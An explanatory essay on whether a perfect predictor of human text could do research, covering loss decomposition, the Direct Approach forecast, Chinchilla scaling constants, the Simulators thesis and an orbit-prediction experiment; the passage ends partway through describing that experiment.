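# Whether perfect prediction of human text implies the ability to do research

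## What a text predictor is, and what "perfect" and "research" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. During training it receives passages that people have written, and at each position it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network to raise the probability of what did come next. Models built this way now write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. Some forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, extrapolate from this training task. The reasoning is that a model that predicted human writing perfectly could do what the writers do, and since some of the writers are scientists, it could do science. People who argue about this inference often mean different things by "perfectly" and "do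 science", and separating those meanings resolves part of the disagreement.

### Predicting one token

A text predictor is a model that takes the text so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or part of a word. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, has 100,278 distinct tokens, which average a little under five characters each on web text. Choosing one of the tokens is a separate step, which is why Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, advises against the common phrase "predict the next best word".

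Suppose that a cancer paper contains the words "In the treated mice, tumour growth was" and that, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three tokens can follow. The table gives each token's true probability, the probability that a slightly inaccurate predictor assigns to it, and the predictor's loss if that token comes next.

| Next token | True probability | Predictor's probability | Loss if it comes next |
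|---|---|---|---|
| slower | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 nats |
| unchanged | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 nats |
| faster | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.61 nats |

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Suppose the predictor gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and they actually follow 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Its average loss is then 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.99 nats. This average is called the cross-entropy loss, and training reduces it over an enormous number of tokens.

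A predictor with the true probabilities in its output would still pay something here, about 0.90 nats on average, because the three continuations really are open. That remainder is the entropy of the next token. The other 0.09 nats come from the predictor's errors, and their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution p and the predictor's distribution q:

cross-entropy loss = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

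The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the entropy is the irreducible loss, the lowest any predictor can reach, and the KL divergence is the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that this decomposition is exact for any model.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a model's loss on a given word does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is error. Researchers estimate the entropy floor by training models of increasing size on increasing amounts of text, fitting a curve to the losses, and extrapolating to the level the curve approaches. The best-known fit, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann et al., 2022), puts the floor at 1.69 nats per token. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, converts this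 to about 0.54 bits per character and compares it with older estimates of the entropy of English, most of which are near 0.8. Most of the older estimates are upper bounds, so the numbers do not strictly conflict, but the floor is uncertain enough to affect judgments of how close a current model is to perfect.

### From single tokens to whole documents

The chain rule of probability connects the training target, which looks very local, to papers and books. By this rule, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end.

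P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Sampling produces text from a predictor by drawing one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appending it, running the predictor again on the longer text, and repeating. Aboulalaâ shows that this gives an exact draw from the predictor's distribution over whole texts, even though each step draws only one token. Commercial systems usually adjust the probabilities first, by favouring the likelier tokens or excluding the unlikely ones, because an imperfect predictor can give implausible tokens too much probability. If it gives them 3% at each step, a sampled text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it will continue from the mistake.

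The KL divergence obeys a chain rule too. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, state it for two variables: the divergence between two joint distributions equals the divergence on the first variable plus the expected divergence on the second, given the first. Applying this repeatedly along a text gives

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E [ D( P(· | preceding text) ‖ Q(· | preceding text) ) ]

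where P is the true distribution of whole documents, Q is the predictor's, and the expectation runs over preceding texts drawn from P. Every term in the sum is zero or positive. If the divergence is zero for every token, after every beginning that real text can have, the sum is zero, and then P and Q are the same distribution over whole documents. A paper that human authors would write with a probability of one in a billion comes out of the predictor one time in a billion.

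A predictor that handled each sentence well but lost track of the argument over ten pages would assign wrong probabilities to some of the tokens on those pages, so it would not be perfect. A perfect predictor also reproduces human flaws as often as they occur. If 2% of human papers draw a conclusion that contradicts their own results table, 2% of the papers sampled from the predictor do too.

The expectation in the equation covers only beginnings that occur with some probability in real text. After a beginning of probability zero, the predictor can output anything, so the guarantee doesn't cover a prompt that no person would ever write. The equation also doesn't guarantee that the predictions can feasibly be computed. Every distribution factors into next-token probabilities, as Arnon and colleagues point out, but those probabilities may be very hard to compute, for instance where a text gives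 a large number and then its prime factors. A predictor with zero divergence is a mathematical ideal, and the definition doesn't imply that anyone could build one.

### Three meanings of "perfect"

Taken literally, a perfect predictor would give probability 1 to every token that comes next. No predictor can do this, because the preceding text does not determine the next token. At the floor of 1.69 nats per token that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for web text, the best possible predictor would give the actual next token a probability of about 18% (a geometric average), and it would give any particular 5,000-token paper a probability of about one in 10^3,670. The floor for papers may differ, so the last figure is only a rough guide to scale. Hardly anyone defends the literal reading, but it is easy to assume without noticing. A perfect predictor of next year's physics papers would need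 the right probabilities for next year's measurements, but it would not need to know the results.

"Perfect predictor", without further qualification, means a predictor that matches the true conditional probabilities, so its reducible loss is zero. This is the useful reading of the phrase, but it leaves open which text counts and how much of it the predictor receives.

Aboulalaâ defines the true probability of a passage as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length in the language. This is clear enough for short passages. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, so almost any page of a real paper occurs exactly once. The true probability of the next token on page four then depends on the process that produces papers, that is, on what these authors, or others in their position, might have written. Counting passages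 in a corpus can't determine it. A table of the frequencies of existing documents would also fail, because it gives every new document a probability of zero.

The choice of population therefore changes what a perfect predictor is. The population could be the whole web, peer-reviewed physics, or everything written before 2020, and a perfect predictor of text written before 2020 may not be perfect for papers written in 2030. The measured loss also depends on the kind of text. Scheibner and colleagues found poems considerably harder to predict than Wikipedia articles or general web pages. In any population, a high probability marks a passage as typical, so a false claim that many authors repeat is still probable.

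On average, more preceding text never raises the entropy, a standard fact that *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relies on. Suppose the paper in the mouse example prints a table of tumour measurements a page earlier. A predictor that sees the table might rightly give 0.98 to whichever outcome the measurements support and split the rest, which would lower the entropy from 0.90 nats to about 0.11. A predictor with room for only the last sentence could be as good as its input allows and still have a loss of 0.90 nats. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) derives that the difference between the two entropies is exactly the divergence between the best predictor limited to the shorter text and the full distribution.

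How far back the useful information goes is an empirical question. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that the benefit of extra context levels off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the game with four language models, and on web text the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so the falling loss could reflect quirks of the models. But the researchers also found faint statistical dependence between characters thousands of positions apart by counting directly in the text, without a model. Ten thousand characters is less than half of a 4,000-word paper, so a predictor that is perfect given only a short window of context may be far from perfect on research writing.

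In the third, practical sense, a predictor is perfect if it comes close enough to pass as human for a given length. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, ask how many tokens a judge must read before reliably telling a model's output from a human expert's. The divergence may be above zero, provided it is small. Since per-token divergences add up, a steady gap becomes detectable in a long enough text, so the claim must specify a length. A model might pass over the length of an abstract but fail over a full paper. The claim must also specify a judge, because human readers miss differences that an ideal statistical test would catch.

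### Three meanings of "able to do research"

The least demanding definition of research is writing papers that look real. Liu uses a version of this definition, treating peer review as a Turing test and counting artificial general intelligence as achieved when AI scientists can get papers past the reviewers. But reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so a paper can look real and still report data that nobody collected.

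A more demanding meaning of research is producing findings that are new and correct in fields where text suffices. A proof is the clearest case, since the reader can check it from the page. A derivation in theoretical physics, an algorithm, or a link between two published results that nobody had connected would also qualify. The loss has no term for correctness, and Aboulalaâ stresses that it has no term that refers to the world at all. If perfect prediction leads to correct findings, it must therefore do so indirectly.

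Research can also mean running an empirical programme, which involves choosing a question, building or buying the apparatus, taking measurements, noticing that an instrument has drifted, and changing the plan when the results turn out wrong. A text predictor outputs only text, so a person or a machine must carry out its instructions and feed the observations back into its input. The claim that perfect prediction implies research ability then concerns the judgement behind those instructions.

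People in this debate combine these meanings differently. In the Direct Approach, Barnett and Besiroglu pair passing as human over a long text with competence at the task behind the text. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* opens with the question of whether the difficulty of predicting all the text on the internet is limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it. It uses "perfect" in the matching sense, and the ability in question is solving hard problems, which requires no laboratory. Sceptics who answer that science requires looking at the world have the empirical programme in mind. Others, who object that plausible text need not be true, dispute the step from papers that look real to findings that are correct. All of these people could be right, since a perfect predictor might prove theorems and still be unable to find out from text alone whether a new compound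 damages the liver.

### Base models and models trained further

All of this concerns base models, which are trained only to predict text. Most people use systems that have had further training. Developers typically train a base model on examples of the behaviour they want, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks judge to be good. One common form of reward training includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Aboulalaâ gives the ideal result for this form: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. This deliberately makes highly rewarded responses more common than they were in human text. It also moves the model away from the true distribution, so its next-token probabilities become less accurate as predictions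 of what people write. When such a system makes a discovery, the cause may be the prediction training, the reward training, or both, so we cannot tell from the discovery alone what a perfect predictor would do.

The label "next-token predictor" describes how a model is trained and doesn't imply that its internal mechanism is crude. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay, gives an example from research at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Inside the network, quantities such as the number of characters so far lie along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and the computation rotates these curves to compare them. Nobody designed this mechanism; it emerged in training because it lowered the loss. Much of the dispute is about what else might emerge as the loss approaches its lowest possible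 value.

The question is whether a perfect predictor of human text, given a suitable beginning to continue, would produce new and correct findings, and whether it could direct empirical work. Some people say yes, either because only a competent source could produce papers indistinguishable from those of competent researchers, or because nobody can predict research writing well without modelling the research it reports. Others go further and argue that prediction is harder than writing, so the predictor would have to surpass the writers. Some skeptics argue that published text leaves out most of the process, practical skill and contact with experiment that research depends on. Others argue that a predictor of human text reproduces typical human research and cannot go beyond it. Some also doubt that the training loss depends much on research, since a predictor might come very close to the lowest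 achievable loss while still predicting the few decisive tokens badly. An intermediate view is that a perfect predictor would contain the ability in some form, but that getting it out would take careful prompting, search or reinforcement learning.

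## The argument that indistinguishable papers imply a competent researcher

The most developed version of the argument that predicting text implies the ability to do research is the Direct Approach, a forecasting method that Barnett and Besiroglu published through Epoch AI in 2023. They assume that if expert readers can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model is at least as competent as the scientists. The method converts a model's reducible loss into the number of tokens a reader needs to tell the difference, and compares that number with the length of a paper.

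### How a judge tells a model from a human

Suppose a judge must decide whether a human or a model wrote a stream of text. An ideal judge knows the exact probability distributions of human text and model text. For each token, this judge divides the probability that a human would write it by the probability that the model would, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total.

In the mouse example, human authors continue with "slower" 60% of the time, and the model gives that word a probability of 40%. Reading "slower" therefore adds ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41 nats, in favour of a human author. Reading "faster" subtracts 0.69 nats, because the model gives that word twice the human probability. If a human did write the text, this token adds an average of 0.09 nats to the total, which equals the model's reducible loss on the token.

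The judge keeps reading until the total crosses a threshold in one direction or the other. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test, and Abraham Wald developed the theory in the 1940s. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, so the thresholds lie at plus and minus ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. One time in ten the total crosses the wrong threshold. The average total when the judge stops is therefore 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats, and dividing it by the average gain per token gives the expected amount of reading:

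expected tokens ≈ (0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9 / Δ ≈ 1.76 / Δ

Here Δ is the reducible loss in nats per token. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the number of tokens that a given judge needs to reach a decision. Halving the reducible loss doubles the k-performance. Liu derives a simpler version, ln 10 / Δ, by setting the odds at 10 to 1 and ignoring wrong decisions.

The formula assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate. To justify this, Barnett and Besiroglu model language as a stationary ergodic process, which roughly means that one very long text has the same statistics as the whole language. They acknowledge that real language isn't like this. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* suggests that texts containing new discoveries may break the assumption. Sempere also doubts that the judge's certainty ends up close to the threshold.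 A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake, as image generators did with hands. A single token could then push the judge's certainty far past the threshold.

The direction of the divergence also matters. Training loss measures how badly the model predicts human text, D(human‖model). A judge reading the model's text gains evidence at the rate D(model‖human), which training loss doesn't measure. The two can differ even when the model is close to human, although Liu treats them as equal in that case. For example, a model that gives a little probability to sentences no person would write has only slightly higher training loss, but the judge identifies it as soon as it produces one.

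### The slowdown factor

No human reader knows the probabilities exactly. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that a human judge updates in the same direction as the ideal judge but more slowly, dividing each piece of evidence by a constant, the slowdown factor. They show that a judge who notices only a fixed fraction of the evidence behaves the same way on average, so noticing a fiftieth of it means a slowdown factor of 50. They then multiply the k-performance by the slowdown factor.

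Nobody had measured this factor when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online version of the forecast, its median is 53 and its 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 290. Epoch AI took these values from an internal poll and describes the factor as perhaps the most subjective of the model's parameters. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers uncover a text word by word, stop when they are 90% sure whether a human wrote it, and earn rewards for speed and good calibration. Liu notes that scoring the volunteers against an ideal judge requires the true probability of human text, which nobody knows. He suggests asking people to distinguish two language models instead, since the probabilities of both are available.

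Liu also made a rough estimate of the slowdown from an online game, "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players guessed correctly 60–70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens, which implies they extracted 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. An ideal judge of GPT-4 should have extracted about 0.14, if GPT-4 followed the Chinchilla scaling law and Liu's figure for its training compute is right. The slowdown would then be a factor of 5 to 14. This estimate is well below Epoch's median, but it is weak evidence because the game used several models and the players could ask questions.

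Sempere objects to modelling human judges with a constant slowdown, as well as to the number. A judge who knows that they update too slowly can correct for it, so it may be better to model judges with an error rate, where they sometimes count evidence for one side as evidence for the other. If so, reading more text would not make up for poor judgement as it would under a constant slowdown.

A larger slowdown makes the forecast date earlier, since a worse judge accepts a worse model. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports that the median arrival date of transformative AI in Epoch's tool was 2033 at the default setting and 2076 with a lower slowdown range of 2 to 5.

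### A worked example with the Chinchilla constants

The remaining ingredient that Barnett and Besiroglu used is the Chinchilla scaling law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind express the loss as follows:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss and the other two terms make up the reducible loss.

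DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term is 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163. They add up to a reducible loss of about 0.247 nats per token. An ideal judge needs 1.76 / 0.247, or about 7 tokens, to be 90% sure. A judge 50 times slower would need about 350 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs.

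A scientific paper is much longer. Epoch AI estimates an average of 5,600 tokens (8.4 pages of 500 words, at three quarters of a word per token), but its range for the k-performance that would be transformative is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. If the paper has 10,000 tokens and the judge has a slowdown of 50, the reducible loss must fall to 1.76 × 50 / 10,000, or about 0.009 nats per token, which is 1/28 of Chinchilla's. With a slowdown of 10, which is closer to Liu's estimate, it must fall to 0.0018.

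The scaling law also gives the compute needed to reach such a loss. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), and for any compute budget, one choice of N and D gives the lowest loss. Assuming a slowdown of 10 and a 4,000-word paper, Liu calculated that a model would need about two billion times the compute of GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, as he guessed, this would cost about 200 years of world economic output. He concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT.

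### How far the constants can be trusted

Two years after the scaling law appeared, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found errors in its third and most-used fitting procedure. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the colours of the points in one of DeepMind's plots and fitted the law again. Barnett was a co-author, so the people who built the Direct Approach were correcting its main input. The published value of β, 0.28, was a rounding of 0.2849, which matters when the number raised to that power is in the billions. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early, as a lead author on the original work confirmed. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains another fit, based on DeepMind's runs on C4, a different collection of web text.

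The table shows the same example calculated with each set of constants. The last column is the compute needed to keep a judge with a slowdown of 50 unsure over 10,000 tokens.

| Constants | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss at Chinchilla's size | Tokens, ideal judge | Tokens, 50 times slower | Compute for a 10,000-token paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as printed | 1.69 | 0.247 | 7 | 356 | 1 × 10^33 FLOP |
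| Chinchilla, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.227 | 8 | 386 | 7 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 2024 re-fit | 1.82 | 0.157 | 11 | 561 | 6 × 10^30 FLOP |
| C4 fit | 1.87 | 0.155 | 11 | 565 | 7 × 10^30 FLOP |

The re-fit lowers Chinchilla's reducible loss by more than a third and the compute for a paper by a factor of about 200. The loss required for a paper, 0.009 nats, doesn't depend on the constants. But even the lowest compute estimate in the table is about ten million times Chinchilla's, and the re-fitted law would require about 3.5 quadrillion training tokens, 2,500 times as many as Chinchilla used. With a slowdown of 10 instead of 50, the compute under the re-fit rises by a factor of about 8,000.

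An extrapolation this long is sensitive to small errors. Sempere noted early on that a law with so many adjustable constants could fit almost anything, though he thought a forecast conditional on the law was still useful. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) has since measured the problem by taking four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, and searching for other constants that fit the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When these fits were extrapolated to around 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of the difference came from the standard procedure missing the best fit, but on synthetic data the estimates from two fits that were both within 1% of the best still differed 75-fold.

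Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 nats for the irreducible loss, over three times the 0.009 nats that a paper allows, so nobody could tell from a model's total loss whether it had reached the target. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the balance between parameters and tokens that DeepMind recommended from its law, but that advice doesn't depend on knowing the irreducible loss to a hundredth of a nat.

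Epoch AI has not withdrawn the Direct Approach, and its interactive page still doesn't use the new constants. The page's update log ends in March 2024, when Epoch switched off the interactive controls during a website redesign. Earlier entries record changes to the forecast. In July 2023, for example, Epoch lowered the compute requirements to account for their being an upper bound. Median arrival dates across versions range from 2029, on the current page, to 2036, in an earlier version recorded in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch says none of these dates is its considered view. When Convergence Analysis put the 2024 re-fit into the original code, whose settings differ from the page's, the median moved from 2054 to 2044. Barnett wrote when he introduced the method that it would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he hoped it could be a better foundation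 than the alternatives.

### Whether indistinguishable means competent

These uncertainties affect dates and budgets, but not the case of a perfect predictor. Its reducible loss is zero whatever the constants are, so a judge who sees only its text gets no evidence about whether a human wrote it, however much they read. In that case, the only premise left to question is that indistinguishability implies competence.

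Barnett argues by contradiction that indistinguishable output implies competence. Suppose that a model's output is indistinguishable from that of competent people but that the model is less competent than they are. Then its work has some defect that theirs lacks, and a judge could tell the two apart by looking for that defect. Barnett and Besiroglu give chess as an example. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, and nearly all games end before then, the program is probably about as strong as a grandmaster. They also argue that a model has learned to program, at least in a functional sense, if it writes long, original programs that resemble human ones in every relevant respect, including whether they compile and run.

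The proof works when a defect would show in the output and the judge can see it. Both conditions hold for chess, where the skill consists entirely of playing the moves, and for programs, whose code can be run. The second is harder to meet when the judge is human. With a slowdown of 50, a human judge can pass a 10,000-token paper from a model that an ideal judge would catch after about 200 tokens. That model can differ from human authors by 88 nats over the paper. This is enough for it, at each of 19 places in every paper, to give a hundredth of the proper probability to a token that human authors almost always write there. If the argument depends on those tokens, the paper may be worthless. An expert would probably notice such mistakes faster than small oddities of style, but in that case a single slowdown factor doesn't describe the judge, and the calculated loss doesn't guarantee competence.

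The premise also doesn't establish how good the imitated people are. The definition of k-performance compares a model with a human expert, but the scaling law measures divergence from internet text, written mostly by non-experts. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the law applies only to the models and data that DeepMind used. The average loss over mixed text could also be small while the loss on papers is larger.

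The premise is that indistinguishability implies competence. The converse is false, since a program can play Go far better than any person and still be easy to distinguish from one. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the compute needed to imitate people as an upper bound on the compute needed to match their performance, because some other kind of training may need less. Epoch AI calls it a "soft" upper bound and thinks it unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if AI continues to rely on the same kind of model. Sempere recommended publication but thought that Barnett and Besiroglu should have made it clearer that the estimate is an upper bound. The bound holds only if the premise is true, so anyone who rejects the premise has no reason to think that the calculated compute would be enough.

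### A paper as a stand-in for research

Barnett applies the argument to science by treating research as the writing of good papers. He grants that research also involves proposing hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data. But he argues that if the papers are good, and not fraudulent or the result of trying analyses until one came out significant, the process that produced them presumably carries out all the essential steps.

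The argument depends heavily on the condition that the papers are not fraudulent, which the loss can't establish. Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge use any tools, but their calculation covers only the evidence in the text. A judge with a laboratory could repeat the experiments and find that a model's papers fail more often than human ones, even if the two sets of texts had identical distributions.

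The length of a paper is also probably the wrong horizon. Physicists have written laws of nature in a single line after years of work, and the reasoning behind them was far longer. Convergence Analysis suggests that a judge might reasonably want to read more of a scientist's work before accepting the model as equivalent. When they raised the horizon tenfold, to about ten papers, the median date moved from 2033 to 2057. The extra length makes no difference for a perfect predictor, but the comparison still leaves out the steps that never reached any of the papers.

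A more basic objection is that most science requires observing the world. Laboratories spend heavily on equipment because researchers can't find out by reading whether their ideas are right. Existing text may be enough to predict the results of some experiments, but not all of them. When a reader raised this objection, Barnett agreed and replied that his main aim was to predict when language models would be able to reason reliably at a human level over long stretches of text. He added that such models might not have a large scientific or economic effect straight away, since "science requires a lot more than thinking well". He gave a similar answer to the objection that important papers go beyond the distribution of earlier ones. He also called it questionable to assume, as his forecast did, that transformative AI would follow once such models existed.

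Epoch AI set the horizon at the length of a scientific paper, reasoning that a model able to produce scientific work indistinguishable from real work would probably be transformative. Barnett interprets the horizon more narrowly, as a measure of how long a model can sustain an argument. A model that could write indistinguishable papers could be expected to carry through a derivation, criticise a design or interpret a table of results as well as the authors it imitates. Whether it could also choose the next experiment and learn from the outcome would depend on how much of that skill writing papers requires.

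## The argument that predicting research writing requires modelling the research

The Direct Approach considers only a model's output, regardless of how the model produces it. Another argument that text predictors could do research starts from what prediction requires. Authors choose their words because of what they believe, and researchers' beliefs depend partly on evidence, which depends on how the world is. A predictor that sees only the words can therefore improve its predictions by inferring the beliefs, evidence and facts that led to them. On this view, a predictor can't approach the lowest possible loss on research writing without modelling the research.

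### From words back to their causes

Probability theory gives the argument an exact form. Let z stand for a hidden cause, such as whether the drug in the mouse example works. The best possible prediction is then

P(next token | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) × P(next token | z, text)

Each term multiplies the probability of a cause, given the text so far, by the probability of the token if that cause is real. Suppose authors write "slower" 90% of the time when a drug works and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If the text so far gives the drug a 50% chance of working, the right probability for "slower" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.60. If an earlier paragraph mentions that the drug blocks a protein these tumours need, and this raises the chance that it works to 80%, the right probability becomes 0.78. A predictor that can't connect the protein with the tumour stays at 0.60 and has a reducible loss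 of about 0.07 nats at this point.

The equation determines the probabilities that the best predictor outputs, but not how the predictor computes them. A network might output 0.78 without any internal quantity that corresponds to the drug's effectiveness.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made the argument informally in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He accepted that prediction is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world produces them. He included people's thoughts and feelings in that reality, and suggested that a good enough predictor could extrapolate how a person wiser than any real one would behave.

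Ilya Sutskever illustrates the argument with a detective novel. On the last page the detective announces the murderer's name, and the predictor has to fill it in. With eight suspects, a predictor that has followed none of the plot gives each a probability of 1/8 and has a loss of 2.08 nats. A predictor that has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 nats. But a predictor might also learn from other novels that the murderer is seldom the obvious suspect and is often a friendly character from the early chapters. If this pattern raises the probability of the right name to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.92 nats. The predictor has then made more than half of the possible gain without using the clues, though it needs them to make the rest.

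Scientific writing seems a favourable case for the argument. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), regularities in scientific text track real causes because the writers understand those causes. For example, a textbook chapter on linked oscillators explains how intervening on the middle one affects the outer ones, so a model can learn the effect without doing the experiment. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes text as indirect evidence about hidden states and predicts that models built from it will be stronger on causal and abstract relations than on exact quantities or perception.

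### The "Simulators" thesis

The pseudonymous writer janus developed the argument in the September 2022 essay *Simulators*. As Astral Codex Ten explains the essay's central comparison, physics governs how events play out, and a GPT model, applied repeatedly through sampling, governs how texts play out according to the rules and genres of language. janus calls the model a simulator and distinguishes it from the characters in its text. A student who fails an exam obeys the laws of physics, but the failure isn't a fault in physics. Similarly, a foolish character in the text doesn't show that the model is incapable of better.

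janus also argues that the most capable author in a collection doesn't set the limit on what a predictor can learn from it. The texts together reflect regularities of the world that no single author may have grasped. Physicists infer laws from many observed paths, and janus sees minimising predictive loss as the same kind of inference.

Supporters summarise the argument as a chain of premises. Text models reality, since people write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. A language model models text. Modelling is transitive, so a language model models reality. Supporters add that measurements, log files and experimental records describe the world quite directly, and that their format usually distinguishes them from fiction.

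The weakest premise is transitivity. Someone can know a tourist map perfectly and still not know the streets it leaves out. Proponents of the argument concede that nobody has written down all human knowledge, and that the existing text may fit several possible worlds, so even perfect prediction might not identify the actual one. They also concede that facts nobody knows may be impossible to learn this way, and that actual networks may be unable to achieve what is possible in principle. They still expect that predicting text with arbitrarily high accuracy would require superhuman general intelligence.

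Critics of *Simulators* objected that the training loss rewards accurate predictions however the network computes them, so the network does not have to simulate a laboratory over time. Defenders replied that the essay describes sampling, where the state that changes is the text. Read this way, the thesis is easy to accept but implies little about research. The argument for research ability needs the stronger claim that a predictor's probabilities must reflect the underlying causes wherever they affect what people write.

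### What a predictor pays for a result it can't work out

Consider an invented report of a clinical trial in which 37 of 120 patients who took a drug relapsed, as did 54 of 118 who took a placebo. The authors then write that the relative risk of relapse was 0.67, which is (37/120) / (54/118) after rounding. Suppose that "67" is a single token and that "0." has already appeared. A predictor that recognises this kind of sentence but can't divide might spread its probability evenly over the 70 values from 0.30 to 0.99. Its loss would be ln 70, or 4.25 nats. A predictor that does the division might give "67" a probability of 0.95, leaving some room for statistical adjustments and authors' errors, and its loss would be 0.05 nats.

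But authors usually state the result in the abstract, before the counts, and often hint at it in the title. The predictor therefore can't calculate the result by division when it first appears. Knowledge of similar drugs might narrow the range to 20 values and lower the loss to 3.0 nats. When the figure appears again in the results section, the predictor can copy it.

Arithmetic is still useful when a predictor can copy the ratio, but it now helps predict the count of relapses instead. Given a relative risk of 0.67 and the placebo figures, the count must be 37, since 36 would give 0.66 and 38 would give 0.69. A predictor that can't work backwards to this count, but recognises that the drug group did better, might spread its probability over the 40 counts from 14 to 53.

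| Order of the text | Token | Loss without arithmetic | Loss with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts first | "67" after the counts | 4.25 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Abstract first | "67" in the abstract | 4.25 nats | 4.25 nats |
| Abstract first | "37" in the results | 3.69 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Abstract first | "67" again in the results | 0.05 nats | 0.05 nats |

By the chain rule, the order in which a set of numbers appears doesn't affect a perfect predictor's expected total loss on them. It only determines which inferences help predict which tokens.

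In derivations, too, some tokens are harder to predict than others. If the authors print every line, the last line may require only one step of algebra, so a predictor can get it right without being able to find the derivation. The harder tokens are those where the authors choose a substitution or a lemma that turns out to work. Predicting that choice well requires some ability to judge which approaches will succeed.

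Most tokens in a paper are much easier to predict than the result of the division. "Interval" follows "95% confidence" by convention, whatever the drug does, so a model can have a low average loss and still get the division wrong. A perfect predictor can't, but a model with a low loss may not make an inference that perfect prediction would require.

### The orbit experiment

Planetary motion can test whether accurate prediction leads to the underlying cause. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and his model predicted positions precisely. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a gravitational force, which also accounts for much that Kepler's geometry can't. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a next-token predictor trained on orbits would learn Newton's mechanics.

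They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicted every planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

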